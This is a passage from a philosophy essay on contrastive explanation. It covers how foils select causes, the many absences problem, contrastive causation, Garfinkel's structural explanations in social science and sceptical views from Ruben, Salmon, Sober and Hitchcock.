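We also need to describe the cause at the right level of detail. Suppose Hugo burps in front of Regina and feels embarrassed. He would not have felt embarrassed if he hadn't done something in front of somebody, but "he did something in front of somebody" is a poor explanation. Some philosophers add rules about how specific a cause must be. Ylikoski thinks we only need the foil, which is that Hugo remains his normal, nervous self. Hugo breathes in front of Regina without embarrassment, so merely doing something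 in her presence doesn't make the difference.

### Cases with no second instance

Lipton's account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. The obvious explanation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell is that the temperature rose, but this doesn't compare the thermometer with another one where the temperature stayed the same. The same problem arises when a particle passes through a field and swerves instead of travelling in a straight line. Lipton suggests extending the account by considering how the past would have been different, but he does not work this out.

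Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, say that in such cases we have to construct a history for the foil that branches off from the actual one. It isn't always clear where it should branch. In one of their examples, Clover leaves the milk out of the fridge and it goes off. She always puts it back, but that morning she got a phone call about a job interview and forgot. We could make the alternative history begin when she should have put the milk away, or earlier, with no phone call. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock accept both explanations, though they think we might prefer the one about the call. So the foil, that the milk stays fresh, and the facts together don't determine a single explanation.

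Ylikoski's theory does not require a second instance. He calls it a contrastive counterfactual theory, because an explanation should tell us what would have happened if things had been different. On this theory, a factor explains why P happened rather than Q if and only if:

- it belongs to a causal process that led to P; and
- there is a mechanism which ensures that P happens instead of Q because of that factor.

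In the thermometer, the mechanism is that mercury expands as it warms. We may know the mechanism only in outline, but we have to know something about it. Ylikoski's example of a failure is the doctor in Molière who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lewis is more lenient towards the doctor, pointing out that the remark at least rules out some possibilities, such as that opium does nothing and the merchants secretly give their customers a real sleeping drug.

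### Several differences at once

Two real cases nearly always differ in more than one way. Ylikoski reports that Lipton suggested ways to choose among the differences, such as preferring a cause that gives us new information or one that was sufficient for the effect. The mechanism requirement also rules out some differences. Smith may be taller than Jones, but no mechanism connects height with paresis. If several differences did affect the outcome, we still need to know how much each contributed.

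In *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, Northcott (2012) proposes measuring the strength of a cause as y_A − y_C. Here y_A is the value of the effect Y given the actual state of the cause, and y_C is the value Y would have had if the cause had been in some other state that we choose for comparison, with everything else unchanged.

Suppose Johnson took steroids, trained harder than usual and beat Christie by 0.2 seconds. Without the steroids he would have lost by 0.1 seconds, and without the extra training he would still have won by 0.1 seconds. If Y is his winning margin, the strength of the steroids is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3 seconds, and that of the training is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 seconds. Both helped, but only the steroids made the difference between winning and losing. The strengths add up to 0.4 seconds, which is more than the margin, so we can't treat them as shares of it.

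A cause's strength depends on the comparison. People usually consider a gas leak a more important cause of a fire than oxygen, and Northcott says this is because they compare the fire with normal cases. Normally there is oxygen but no leak, so the actual and normal states of the oxygen are the same and its strength is zero. If we compare the fire with a room that has no oxygen, the oxygen has as much strength as the leak.

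Backup causes are harder to deal with. In an old example that Ylikoski discusses, George sets out across a desert. One enemy has poisoned the water in his can, and another, who doesn't know this, has made a hole in the can. The water leaks out before George needs any, and he dies of thirst. If we ask why he died of thirst, the hole explains it and the poison is irrelevant. If we ask why he died on the journey at all, Ylikoski says we have to mention both, since the poison would have killed him if there had been no hole.

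This seems right, but it doesn't fit easily with the idea that a foil selects among real causes. The poison ran out into the sand before George could drink it, so it is hard to see how it belongs to a process that led to his death, as Ylikoski's theory requires. Northcott's measure doesn't help either. George still dies if we remove only the poison or only the hole, so it gives each a strength of zero.

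### The many absences problem

In the famine example, the government's failure to store food is an absence, which raises a further problem. Clover's milk would have stayed fresh if either she or the Queen had put it in the fridge, yet we don't say that it went off because the Queen failed to do so. Lavelle and colleagues call this the many absences problem. Hempel's model doesn't solve it, because the laws of nature don't distinguish between Clover's failure and the Queen's.

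Lewis accepted in a later paper that such absences are all causes. He thought, for instance, that the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive, though we seldom have reason to mention it. Lavelle and colleagues think it is simpler not to count irrelevant absences as explanations.

Lavelle and colleagues begin by changing Lipton's difference condition. His wording requires something present in the history of the fact and missing from that of the foil, which on a strict reading excludes his own example of the missing food reserves. Lavelle and colleagues also allow the difference to be something missing from the history of the fact and present in that of the foil. Suppose Roger and his twin brother Giles go to sea, and only Roger gets scurvy. Giles ate fresh fruit and vegetables on the voyage and Roger did not, so the explanation is something Roger lacked.

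They also point out that we can reverse any contrast. Suppose a strong swimmer dives into the sea to help someone in trouble, while a weak swimmer stays on the beach. If we ask why the strong swimmer dived in and the other didn't, we might mention his confidence. If we ask why the weak swimmer stayed behind, we would mention her lack of confidence. Both questions are about the same difference, so explaining something by an absence is no more mysterious than explaining it by a presence.

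An absence explains an outcome only if it made the difference between that outcome and the foil. Suppose Daisy's houseplant dies because she didn't water it. In the foil, Daisy looks after the plant as usual and it lives. Her neighbours don't water it in the foil either, so their failure to do so makes no difference.

The nerve gas example is similar. If other people are dying from the gas and none has reached us, its absence explains why they are dying and we aren't. If we are immune, its absence doesn't explain this, though someone might reasonably suggest it. In ordinary circumstances, "why are we alive rather than dying?" has no definite foil, because there are so many ways to die. Lewis would say that the absence of nerve gas is a correct answer that nobody needs to hear, whereas Lavelle and colleagues think it isn't a correct answer until someone specifies the foil.

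One proposed test for contrastive explanations, called difference closure, is to make the history of the fact like that of the foil and see whether the foil then happens. Daisy's housekeeper could use this test to defend himself if she blamed him for her plant's death because he hadn't watered it. If the plant had botrytis, a fungal disease, because Daisy had overwatered it for months, it would have died even if he had watered it.

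This solution only works if the foil already contains the right details. We imagine Daisy, not the Queen, watering the plant because of our expectations about who looks after whose plants. If it were the housekeeper's job, we would imagine him watering it. So these expectations still matter, but they now help to determine the question rather than the answer. A defender of the causal view can accept this, since on that view the asker's interests have always determined the question.

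Absences are less clearly real causes. Ylikoski thinks that when we mention an absence, we are only reporting a difference between two processes, so we needn't suppose that the world contains negative events. Lavelle and colleagues leave the matter open. If Ylikoski is right, a foil sometimes selects things that explain an event but aren't among its causes.

### Whether causation itself is contrastive

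All these accounts treat causation as a relation between two events and bring in the contrast only when somebody wants an explanation. Ylikoski defends this division by arguing that a simple causal claim stays true however we describe the events. Suppose an explosion breaks a water pipe and Jim gets wet, and the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* reports the explosion. The claim that the event reported in the newspaper caused the event that made Jim wet is true, but it explains very little.

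Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that causation is a relation with four places instead of two. Lavelle and colleagues quote his formulation, "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives to the cause and the effect. Gijsbers reports that Northcott defended a four-place view in 2008. Gijsbers also suspects that nearly all recent theories of causation either imply such a view or are compatible with it.

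Schaffer's view helps explain how absences can be causes, even though it seems strange that doing nothing could bring anything about. On his view, Daisy's not watering a plant rather than watering it can cause it to die rather than live, because a chain of events connects watering with survival. Lavelle and colleagues do not adopt this view, though they think it may look like a natural extension of their own account.

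Gijsbers argues that explanations, at least, need a contrast in both the question and the answer. If we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than not eating it, the answer is that he was hungry rather than not hungry. If we ask why Adam rather than someone else ate it, the answer is that he, rather than someone else, was hungry. Neither answer works for the other question.

He uses the same idea to explain when irrelevant details spoil an explanation. It is wrong to say that some salt dissolved in water because a wizard had hexed it with a dissolving spell, since unhexed salt dissolves too. But suppose a sorcerer's apprentice takes a lump from the wrong jar, thinks it is silicon dioxide and asks why it is dissolving. "Because it's hexed salt" is a good answer here, because it contrasts salt with silicon dioxide rather than with unhexed salt.

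If Schaffer and Northcott are right, there is no contrast-independent list of causes for a foil to select from. "The drought caused the famine" would be incomplete. The drought rather than normal rain may have caused the famine, while the drought rather than an equally destructive flood did not. Causation still wouldn't be a matter of opinion, because once we specify the cause, the effect and a contrast for each, the facts determine whether the claim is true. But Gijsbers's examples don't show that we have to accept this view of causation, because they are all explanations. Ylikoski could accept that explanations have contrasts for both the cause and the effect, and still maintain that the drought simply caused the famine.

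## Contrasts in social science: individual and structural explanations

Joe gets drunk at a party and crashes his car on the way home. We might ask why he crashed when other guests, who were just as drunk, got home safely, or why the accident began at one moment rather than the moment before. A complete physical record of the car and the road could answer the second question but would not help with the first. In a review of Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Turner (1984) uses a similar accident to illustrate the book's main idea.

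Garfinkel, who brought the Willie Sutton example into philosophy, called this idea explanatory relativity. In his view, an explanation holds only relative to a set of alternatives, which he called the contrast space (roughly, the contrast class). A more detailed explanation therefore can't always replace a less detailed one, because the two may address different alternatives. For the same reason, people who seem to disagree about society may be answering different questions. Garfinkel thought this was true of many disputes between those who explain social facts by the characteristics of individuals and those who explain them by the structure of society.

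### A class graded on a curve

In one of Garfinkel's examples, a teacher announces that a class of fifty will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. Haslanger (2015) explains in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* that the quality of Mary's exam is not enough to explain her grade. It might have been enough without the curve, but with it, twenty other students could have written original and thoughtful exams and still got Bs. Mary got the A, rather than Bob, because she wrote the best exam in the class. Lipton's difference account gives the same result, because if Bob's exam was also original and thoughtful, those qualities can't explain why Mary got the A and he didn't.

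But Mary's exam doesn't explain why there was only one A. If she had been ill, someone else would have come top, and if everybody had worked twice as hard, there would still have been only one A. The teacher's decision, rather than anything about the students, explains the number of As.

The curve rules out nearly all the possible sets of results. If each of fifty students could get any of three grades, there would be 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible sets. Only 50! / (1! × 24! × 25!), or about 3 × 10¹⁵, have the required numbers of As, Bs and Cs, which is roughly one in 230 million. Garfinkel calls such restrictions structural conditions. Haslanger emphasises that they are facts about the world, not just assumptions that people make in conversation. An explanation of Mary's grade has to distinguish the actual results from the others that the curve allows, so it has to compare her with her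 classmates.

Lichterman and Reed (2014), in *Theory and Contrastive Explanation in Ethnography*, borrow Garfinkel's question of why Richard Nixon won the Republican nomination in 1968. If we ask why he won rather than Romney, Rockefeller or Goldwater, we take for granted that the party nominates only one person, a rule that an account of Nixon's campaign can't explain.

### Salaries and inequality

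Garfinkel thought that incomes were like grades. A market explanation of Joe's salary of $40,000 a year might be that few people have his skills. According to Turner, Garfinkel took the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick to hold that we can only answer questions about why individuals earn what they do, and that "why is there inequality?" is a bad question. Garfinkel replied that we can explain the distribution of income, and that this takes more than explaining what Joe, Jack and George each earn, just as explaining the curve in a class of fifty takes more than explaining each student's grade.

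He made a similar objection to Arthur Jensen and Richard Herrnstein, psychologists who emphasised individual differences in intelligence. He argued that even if these differences explain who reaches the top of society, they don't explain why society has a top and a bottom, because it would be stratified even without such differences.

Garfinkel's own explanation of the distribution was that a social position pays more when the people in it are better organised as a coalition. Turner paraphrases this as advice to join a union or a cartel. If the explanation were right, he asks, why was union membership falling in the United States, and why wasn't England, which had stronger unions, a workers' paradise? These are reasonable doubts about Garfinkel's explanation, but they don't show that he was wrong to separate the two questions.

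A more basic problem with the comparison to grades is that nobody fixes the number of well-paid jobs in advance, the way the teacher fixed the number of As. If more people trained as engineers, firms might create more engineering jobs, or engineers' pay might fall. Either way, facts about individuals would help to explain the distribution of income as well as people's places in it. Morgan and Patomäki (2017), in *Contrast explanation in economics*, are sympathetic to Garfinkel, but they too say that whether large-scale causes matter more than individual ones is an empirical question.

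Some disputes remain even after we distinguish the questions. In *The Philadelphia Negro*, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois studied the position of Black people in Philadelphia. *Unveiling power or why social sciences task is explanation* credits him with showing that Black Americans did menial work because of discrimination, not because they were unfit for other work. These two explanations conflict because both address the contrast between Black and white Americans. Du Bois collected the evidence needed to decide between them.

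### Explaining a part by the whole

Haslanger develops the idea of a structural explanation further. Suppose she stuffs a treat into a ball and throws it for her dog, and the ball rolls into a gully. We could explain how the treat got there by tracing its path through the air and down the hill, but it is simpler to say it was inside a ball that rolled into the gully. This explanation is also more stable, because it would still hold if the wind had been stronger or she had thrown the ball higher. She thinks that when a thing belongs to a whole whose parts constrain one another, we can often explain its behaviour best by explaining what the whole does.

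Haslanger applies this to the question of why women are still worse off economically than men. A biological explanation is that women lack some of the abilities that well-paid jobs require. An individualistic explanation is that more women than men prefer spending time with their children to having such a job. Haslanger's structural explanation, which draws on work by Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd, is about a couple, Lisa and Larry. They are equally talented, educated and experienced, and have no prejudices about who should do what at home. They have a baby but can't afford decent childcare, and women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn. If Lisa and Larry earn the average for their sex, the household has a third more to live on when he keeps his job than when she keeps hers, so Lisa gives up her job. Because many women make this choice, employers expect women to be less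 committed to their careers and pay them less, so other couples face the same choice.

Lisa decided to quit her job because she wanted what was best for her family. But Larry presumably wanted that too, so her motive doesn't explain why she quit rather than him. It also doesn't explain why she quit rather than using a nursery. The pay gap and the price of childcare explain both contrasts, and they apply to any woman in Lisa's position, whatever her personality or upbringing.

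The two explanations need not compete. Haslanger uses Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause, which sets off a process, and a structuring cause, which explains why the process leads to one result rather than another. Suppose Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her arrival explains why he stood up just then, while the etiquette for her subjects explains why he stood up rather than clapping. Similarly, Lisa's decision led her to quit, and her circumstances explain why she made that decision.

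Individualists find it hard to see how a structure could affect people except through what they believe and want. Haslanger accepts that the structure affects Lisa partly through her beliefs about her options. But she thinks it also explains why Lisa has those beliefs, and why women with very different personalities make the same choice. This is a good reply, although Haslanger overstates her case when she calls quitting Lisa's only real option. In Haslanger's own description of the couple, Lisa could also work part-time or take a less demanding job. If so, the structure explains why Lisa rather than her partner makes the sacrifice, but her preferences may help explain which sacrifice she makes.

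### Kinds of contrast

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sort explanations by the questions they answer. They distinguish three kinds of contrastive question, as well as questions about plain facts, which have no explicit contrast. In the table, a and b are the things we ask about, and P and P′ are properties they might have.

| Kind of question | Form | Example | Possible answer |
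|---|---|---|---|
| Property contrast | Why is a P rather than P′? | Why did Lisa quit her job rather than use a nursery? | The family couldn't afford a decent one. |
| Object contrast | Why is a P while b is P′? | Why did productivity grow more slowly in Britain after the war than in similar countries? | British unions and employers bargained locally. |
| Time contrast | Why is a P now, but was P′ before? | Why did British productivity grow faster after the war than before it? | Demand expanded after the war. |
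| Plain fact | Why is a P? | Why do large corporations dominate the American economy? | The state was weak and the law limited shareholders' liability. |

An explanation that answers one contrastive question may not answer another. Khalifa, a philosopher of science, points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than biology. Suppose Jane and John had the same excellent chemistry teacher, and Jane had a poor biology teacher. The teaching may explain why she did better in chemistry than in biology, but not why she did better than John.

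We can't tell from the kind of contrast alone whether an explanation is individual or structural. We also need to know whether the question is about a person or a group, such as a class or a whole society. "Why did Mary get an A while Bob got a B?" compares two students. "Why did the class get one A rather than ten?" is a property contrast about the class.

Van Bouwel and Weber think these differences justify using several kinds of explanation side by side. To explain an object contrast, we only need to know how the two objects differ, so we can ignore any cause they share, even a very important one. But someone asking about a plain fact may need to know that shared cause. Plain facts can also have more than one kind of explanation. In *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, Weber and Van Bouwel (2009) note that Salmon distinguished explanations that give the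 causes of a fact from those that fit it into a unified picture of the world.

If different questions need different information, no single kind of explanation is best for all of them. Each question still has wrong answers, so not every explanation is acceptable. Recognizing that questions differ also doesn't settle disputes over a single contrast, like the one about Black and white workers.

In *Context in mechanism-based explanation*, Pozzoni and Kaidesoja (2021) reach a similar conclusion by looking at researchers' aims. The economist Gary Becker used one model of rational choice to explain marriage, crime, racial discrimination and much else. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained the rise of American corporations through many particular events, including the Irish potato famine and a financial panic in 1837. Becker's approach suits researchers who want a general theory, while Perrow's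 suits those who want to explain a single outcome. A third aim is to learn how causes work in different populations. Pozzoni and Kaidesoja think all three aims are legitimate and complement one another.

### Contrasts in research

The economist Tony Lawson uses contrasts to discover causes. He recommends looking for two situations that, as far as we know, have similar causes and should therefore have similar outcomes. If the outcomes differ, we look for the cause of the difference. For example, we expect a crop to grow about equally well across a field. If one part yields less, we might find that it gets more shade or has worse drainage. This is much like Mill's method of difference, and Lawson offers it as a substitute for the controlled experiments that economists can rarely run.

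The table's questions about British productivity are also his. One economic historian might notice that productivity grew faster than before the war, and another that it grew more slowly than in similar countries. They would then look for different causes, and both might be right.

Lawson reads George Akerlof's paper on used cars in the same way. The surprising contrast is that nearly new cars cost much less than new ones, rather than about the same. Akerlof's explanation is that sellers know whether their cars are defective and buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer a price somewhere between the value of a good car and that of a bad one, which discourages the owners of good cars from selling. The cars on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less.

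Morgan and Patomäki point out other possible causes, such as the status that comes with owning a new car, which many people pay extra for. The contrast alone therefore doesn't tell us how much of the price difference Akerlof's mechanism explains. Morgan and Patomäki also doubt that many economic problems are as simple as the crop example, where people already understand the possible causes and can consider them one by one. Unemployment and inequality are harder to break down this way, and economists disagree about how to define them.

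The economists Philip Arestis, Andrew Brown and Malcolm Sawyer object that researchers often start from a theory rather than a surprise. Lawson can partly accept this, since he thinks that what surprises us depends on what we already believe. A Keynesian and a feminist economist may be surprised by different things.

It is also unclear how far such explanations generalise. Lawson suggests that productivity grew slowly in Britain partly because local groups of workers could resist new technology. But Morgan and Patomäki note that in Sweden, a wage policy associated with social democracy pressured unproductive firms to innovate, while the state retrained workers who lost their jobs. The Swedish case counts against concluding from the British one that unions hold back technology, but it doesn't refute Lawson's explanation, because he blames Britain's decentralised bargaining rather than unions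 in general.

#### Volunteers in Lakeburg

Lichterman and Reed use contrasts in ethnography, where researchers observe people's everyday lives over long periods. Their main example is Lichterman's study of church volunteers in an American city he calls Lakeburg. In most of the volunteers' projects, the volunteers or professionals set the terms of the help. But in two projects, a parish nurse programme and a fund to prevent evictions, the people who received help, or their representatives, had some say in how it worked. Lichterman wanted to know why these two projects differed from the others.

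A coalition called Park Cluster ran both, but it also ran a summer camp and a free meals project that gave the recipients no such say. The people who ate the meals complained repeatedly that they felt demeaned. So it isn't enough to say that Park Cluster was a more enlightened organisation.

Lichterman added two cases to test other explanations. One was a task force that taught churchgoers about welfare reform. If political awareness made the difference, the task force should have formed more equal relationships with the people it wanted to help, but it didn't. The other was an evangelical project that paired church groups with families who had been on welfare. If the evangelical emphasis on deep personal relationships made the difference, this project should have done better, but it didn't either.

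Lichterman argues that the volunteers in the two unusual projects saw themselves as partners rather than helpers. They openly discussed how white, middle-class outsiders like themselves should behave in a poor neighbourhood, whereas volunteers in the other projects cut such conversations short. The comparison within Park Cluster is good evidence for this, though with only eight projects it's hard to rule out every other difference. The explanation also overlaps with what it explains, since seeing people as partners already partly involves giving them a say.

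Theory influenced which comparisons Lichterman made. He studied coalitions of churches because earlier research had suggested they were important, and he and Reed say that comparing committees within single churches would have led to a different causal argument. They also think that researchers who stated their foils could tell real disagreements from "pseudodisputes", in which people explain the same fact with different foils in mind.

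#### How measurement shapes the question

In these examples, the researchers' interests and theories largely determine the contrast. In *Erotetic contextualism, data-generating procedures, and sociological explanations of social mobility*, Khalifa (2004) argues that philosophers have exaggerated the role of interests. Erotetic theories treat explanations as answers to questions, and critics such as Kitcher and Salmon doubt that these theories can separate significant explanations from spurious ones. Some philosophers respond by letting the context of each case impose restrictions, but Khalifa thinks they pay too little attention to how social scientists produce their data.

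Khalifa's case is Peter Blau and Otis Dudley Duncan's *The American Occupational Structure* (1967). Hout (2015), in *What We Know About Social Mobility*, cites the book as a classic example of research that identifies the early-life circumstances that limit people's opportunities. Khalifa shows that the procedures for measuring occupational status and mobility affected several parts of one of the book's explanations.

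Suppose we score every occupation, and one man's job scores ten points higher than his father's, while another man's scores the same as his father's. We can ask why the first man rose and the second didn't. But if we only divide jobs into manual and non-manual, and all four jobs are manual, neither man counts as having moved, so the question doesn't arise. Researchers may choose a measure because of their interests, but once they have collected the data, they can't recover a distinction they didn't record, even if their interests change.

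A measurement problem can lead researchers to replace an individual question with a structural one. Sociologists have long wanted to know how moving up or down in society affects people. To separate the effect of moving from the effects of where people start and end up, they would have to compare people with the same origin and destination but different amounts of mobility. No such people exist, because mobility is the difference between origin and destination. *Social Mobility as Causal Intervention* therefore proposes studying how an intervention would change the distribution of an outcome across the population.

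### Whether the choice of question is subjective or political

If explanations are relative to questions, Turner asks, won't any explanation, "no matter how daft", work for some contrast? The examples suggest not. As with the famine in India, we choose the contrast but not what made the difference. Joe's star sign had no effect on his driving, so it doesn't explain why he crashed and the other guests didn't, or why he crashed that night rather than the night before.

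It is harder to say which questions we should ask. Garfinkel thought that no explanation could be complete, because we could never go through all the possible contrasts. We have to stop somewhere, and he considered the choice of where to stop a value judgement. One of his examples is an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that recommended lobotomies for rioters. It argued that because some people riot and others don't, these individuals must differ in some way that doctors could use to identify potential rioters and operate on them in advance.

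Even if a brain abnormality explained why one man rioted and his neighbour didn't, it might not explain why there was a riot. If bad housing or police violence caused the riot, operating on some residents might not prevent another, just as removing Mary would not change the number of As. The article's question took the conditions in the city for granted, and its recommendation treated them as if nobody could change them. The choice of question can therefore hide a political choice. According to Morgan and Patomäki, Garfinkel thought that individualistic explanations of income also hide a political choice, because they suggest that rich and poor people deserve what they have.

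Structural questions also leave things out. If we only ask why there is inequality, we may never find out that Joe is poor because his employer cheated him. Sociologists and philosophers of science have similarly argued about the "Strong Programme", which looks for social causes of scientific beliefs whether or not the beliefs are true. Nick Tosh and Tim Lewens accused its supporters of unduly restricting the contrasts that historians and sociologists can consider. *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge* responds that Tosh and Lewens are the ones who impose an unacceptable restriction, because they are committed to scientific realism.

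Garfinkel thought that we should prefer questions whose answers identify stable causal relations, and that structural questions often do this better than individual ones. He used the sociologist Christopher Jencks's work on inequality as an example. Individuals' incomes seem to depend largely on chance, but the overall pattern of inequality is stable and we can explain it.

Stability is a good reason to prefer a structural explanation if we want to change the pattern. It matters less to Joe, who wants to know why he didn't get a promotion. Individual explanations can be stable too, since under the teacher's rule whoever writes the best exam gets the A every year. Turner also complains that Garfinkel never makes the idea of a structural explanation clear enough to be interesting, and wishes he had examined some structural explanations that social scientists had already proposed. Haslanger's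 account of how wholes constrain their parts partly fills this gap.

Kincaid (2004), in *Contextualism, explanation and the social sciences*, treats standards of good explanation as empirical claims, typically about causes, that can't be settled on purely formal or conceptual grounds. He takes the same approach to whether social science should reduce its explanations to facts about individuals. On this view, we can't show that inequality has a structural explanation just by analysing the question. We have to find out, for example, whether the number of well-paid jobs changes when more people have the skills to do them. We can still use contrasts to say exactly which causal claim we are testing. But evidence about jobs and skills won't settle whether a government should care more about the distribution of income or about who gets the best-paid jobs.

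## The view that explanation does not need contrasts

Some philosophers doubt that questions of the form "why P rather than Q?" need a theory of their own. David-Hillel Ruben argued in 1987 that a contrastive question is an ordinary question about a slightly more complicated fact. If he is right, any theory of explanation that works for plain facts also works for contrasts, and the foil, Q, only helps us to say which fact we mean.

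### Turning a contrast into a plain fact

The simplest way to do without contrasts is to read "why P rather than Q?" as "why P and not Q?" John Carroll defended this reading, and Temple's exclusion account is similar. But when P rules out Q, "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P, so the foil Q makes no difference to what is being explained.

In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober explains why this is a problem. Suppose Willie Sutton would rob exactly one of a bank, a candy store and a bar. "He robbed the bank and not the candy store" and "he robbed the bank and not the bar" are then each equivalent to "he robbed the bank", so they should have the same explanation. But he may have chosen the bank over the candy store because it had more money, and over the bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing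 to use them. A sceptic could reply that equivalent statements can have different explanations, but would then have to say what the foil contributes.

Ruben's own version avoids this problem. He reads the question as asking why P happened and why P's happening "eclipsed" (roughly, prevented) Q's happening. Robbing the bank prevented Sutton from robbing the candy store and from robbing the bar. These are different facts, so they can have different explanations. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, repeats Lipton's objection that eclipsing doesn't work for compatible foils, since Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it. In a 1990 book, Ruben allowed other relations to replace eclipsing. This accommodates the Smith and Jones case, but like van Fraassen's relevance relation, it needs some limit on which relations count.

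Even where Ruben's translation works, the resulting fact still mentions Q. He may have shown that an ordinary theory of explanation can handle contrasts, but not that we can specify what needs explaining without a foil. Shan adds that reducing contrastive explanations to plain ones would not show that plain ones are more basic, because plain explanations might also reduce to contrastive ones.

### When the contrast is easier to explain

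Lipton argued against all translations that make explaining P part of explaining why P rather than Q. In his example, he went to see *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, one night while *Candide* was on elsewhere. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. But it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all.

Carroll replied that Lipton's preference for modern plays does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers disagrees because a preference only ranks options. If Lipton disliked modern plays but disliked older ones even more, he would still prefer *Jumpers* to *Candide*, but this wouldn't explain why he went to the theatre.

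Gijsbers holds that the contrastive question is easier because it lets us take for granted that Lipton went to one of the two plays. Carroll could accept this and add the assumption to his own account. But then there would no longer be the two separate things to explain that his reading requires.

A contrast can also seem harder to explain than the plain fact. Lipton said that being in the mood for a philosophical play might explain why he saw *Jumpers*, but not why he saw it rather than *Candide*, which is also philosophical. Gijsbers replies that if *Candide* was also on, the mood is relevant to why Lipton saw *Jumpers* but doesn't fully explain it, because it leaves open which philosophical play he would choose.

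A sceptic can escape Lipton's argument by building the assumption that either P or Q happened into the analysis. Hitchcock developed this approach, on which explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P given that either P or Q happened. Shan finds this more promising than the other translations, but doubts that it gets rid of contrasts. A plain explanation that holds only against a limited set of alternatives is close to what defenders of contrasts had in mind.

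### Chance

Wesley Salmon thought that some events have an explanation even though nothing explains why they happened rather than an alternative. Suppose you draw a ball at random from an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red, and the ball is green. Salmon held that the contents of the urn and the random draw explain this unlikely result, but don't explain why the ball was green rather than red. If he is right, it seems we can explain a fact without explaining a contrast.

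Sober agrees with both of Salmon's judgements but denies that they refute the claim that every explanation is contrastive. That claim requires only some foil, which needn't be a red ball. The contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, since there were no purple balls to draw. One might object that nobody was thinking about purple. Sober replies that what comes to mind is a matter of psychology, and that Salmon himself wanted a theory of explanation that didn't depend on psychology.

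This reply works only if the person asking doesn't have to supply the foil. Van Fraassen would find it harder to use, because on his theory the context determines the contrast class. Sober doesn't claim that all explanations are contrastive.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, rejects Salmon's second judgement. Most philosophers of science accept that we can explain an outcome that was not bound to happen, but some deny that we can explain why it happened rather than another. Hitchcock thinks this compromise is untenable. On his account, as Sober presents it, X is relevant to why P rather than Q if

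Pr(P | X and (P or Q)) ≠ Pr(P | P or Q),

given our background knowledge. In other words, we assume that P or Q happened and check whether X changes the probability that it was P.

Suppose you tossed a fair coin to choose between the mixed urn and one with only red balls. Before we know which urn you used, the probability of green is half of 20%, or 10%. Once we know that you used the mixed urn, it rises to 20%. Your use of the mixed urn is therefore relevant to why the ball was green rather than red, even though red was still four times as likely as green.

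Sober objects that this test treats both outcomes alike. The mixed urn also changes the probability of red, from 90% to 80%, so if the ball had been red, the same fact would have been relevant to why it was red rather than green. He thinks an explanation has to favour what happened over the foil. He also sees no reason why we must always assume that P or Q happened, since there may be other possible outcomes. On his own condition, X causally explains why P rather than Q if and only if:

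- X and P are true, and Q is false;
- X adequately describes events or processes that caused P and also caused Q not to happen; and
- X makes P more probable than Q.

The mixed urn fails the last requirement, so it doesn't explain why the ball was green rather than red, just as a coin's fairness doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. These verdicts seem right if we consider only the urn or the coin. But if we are comparing the mixed urn with the all-red one, "because you used the urn with green balls in it" sounds like a good answer to "why green rather than red?" Hitchcock's condition allows this answer, but Sober's does not.

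Sober's condition also separates two questions about paresis that Lipton brought close together. Under this condition, syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, because it gave Smith some chance of the disease and Jones had none. But it doesn't explain why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, because most people with syphilis never get paresis. Gijsbers thinks syphilis is a good explanation in both cases.

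The condition lets defenders of contrasts say how much a theory of chance can explain. Suppose you draw a ball from an urn 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and get 205 green and 795 red. On Sober's account, the contents of the urn explain why each of the 795 was red rather than green, but not why any of the 205 was green rather than red. A true deterministic theory could explain all 1,000 contrasts, though it might need a separate physical explanation for each draw. Salmon asked only whether the urn explains each result, which misses this difference.

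### Whether "because" depends on context

A further objection concerns the meaning of explanatory sentences. In *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?*, Carroll (2020) rejects two claims about what the truth of such a sentence depends on. According to the Contrastivity Thesis, it depends on a contrast that the context supplies. According to the Relevance Thesis, it depends on a relevance relation that the context selects, as in van Fraassen's theory. Carroll calls the combined view enticing and attributes parts of it to van Fraassen, Schaffer and the philosopher of science James Woodward.

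The evidence for the Contrastivity Thesis often comes from pairs of sentences. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Hitchcock imagines that Susan has robbed a sporting goods store, and compares:

- Susan was arrested because she stole the bicycle, rather than buying it.
- Susan was arrested because she stole the bicycle, rather than the skis.

The first sounds true, but the second sounds false if the police don't pay special attention to bicycle thieves and she couldn't have escaped downhill on the skis.

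As with Adam and the apple, the two sentences may differ only because they state different foils. The Contrastivity Thesis is about the shorter sentence, "Susan was arrested because she stole the bicycle", and implies that it can be true in one conversation and false in another even though what happened to Susan is the same. A sceptic can reply that the sentence is true in both conversations but doesn't help someone who wants to know why stealing the bicycle rather than the skis led to her arrest.

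Someone who holds this view still has to explain why the short answer is unhelpful. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests how this might work. It argues that several typical features of explanations, including some that earlier theories built in, emerge from how people converse, provided that "why" and "because" have a certain minimal meaning. On this approach, the contrast could affect what a speaker chooses to mention without affecting whether what they say is true.

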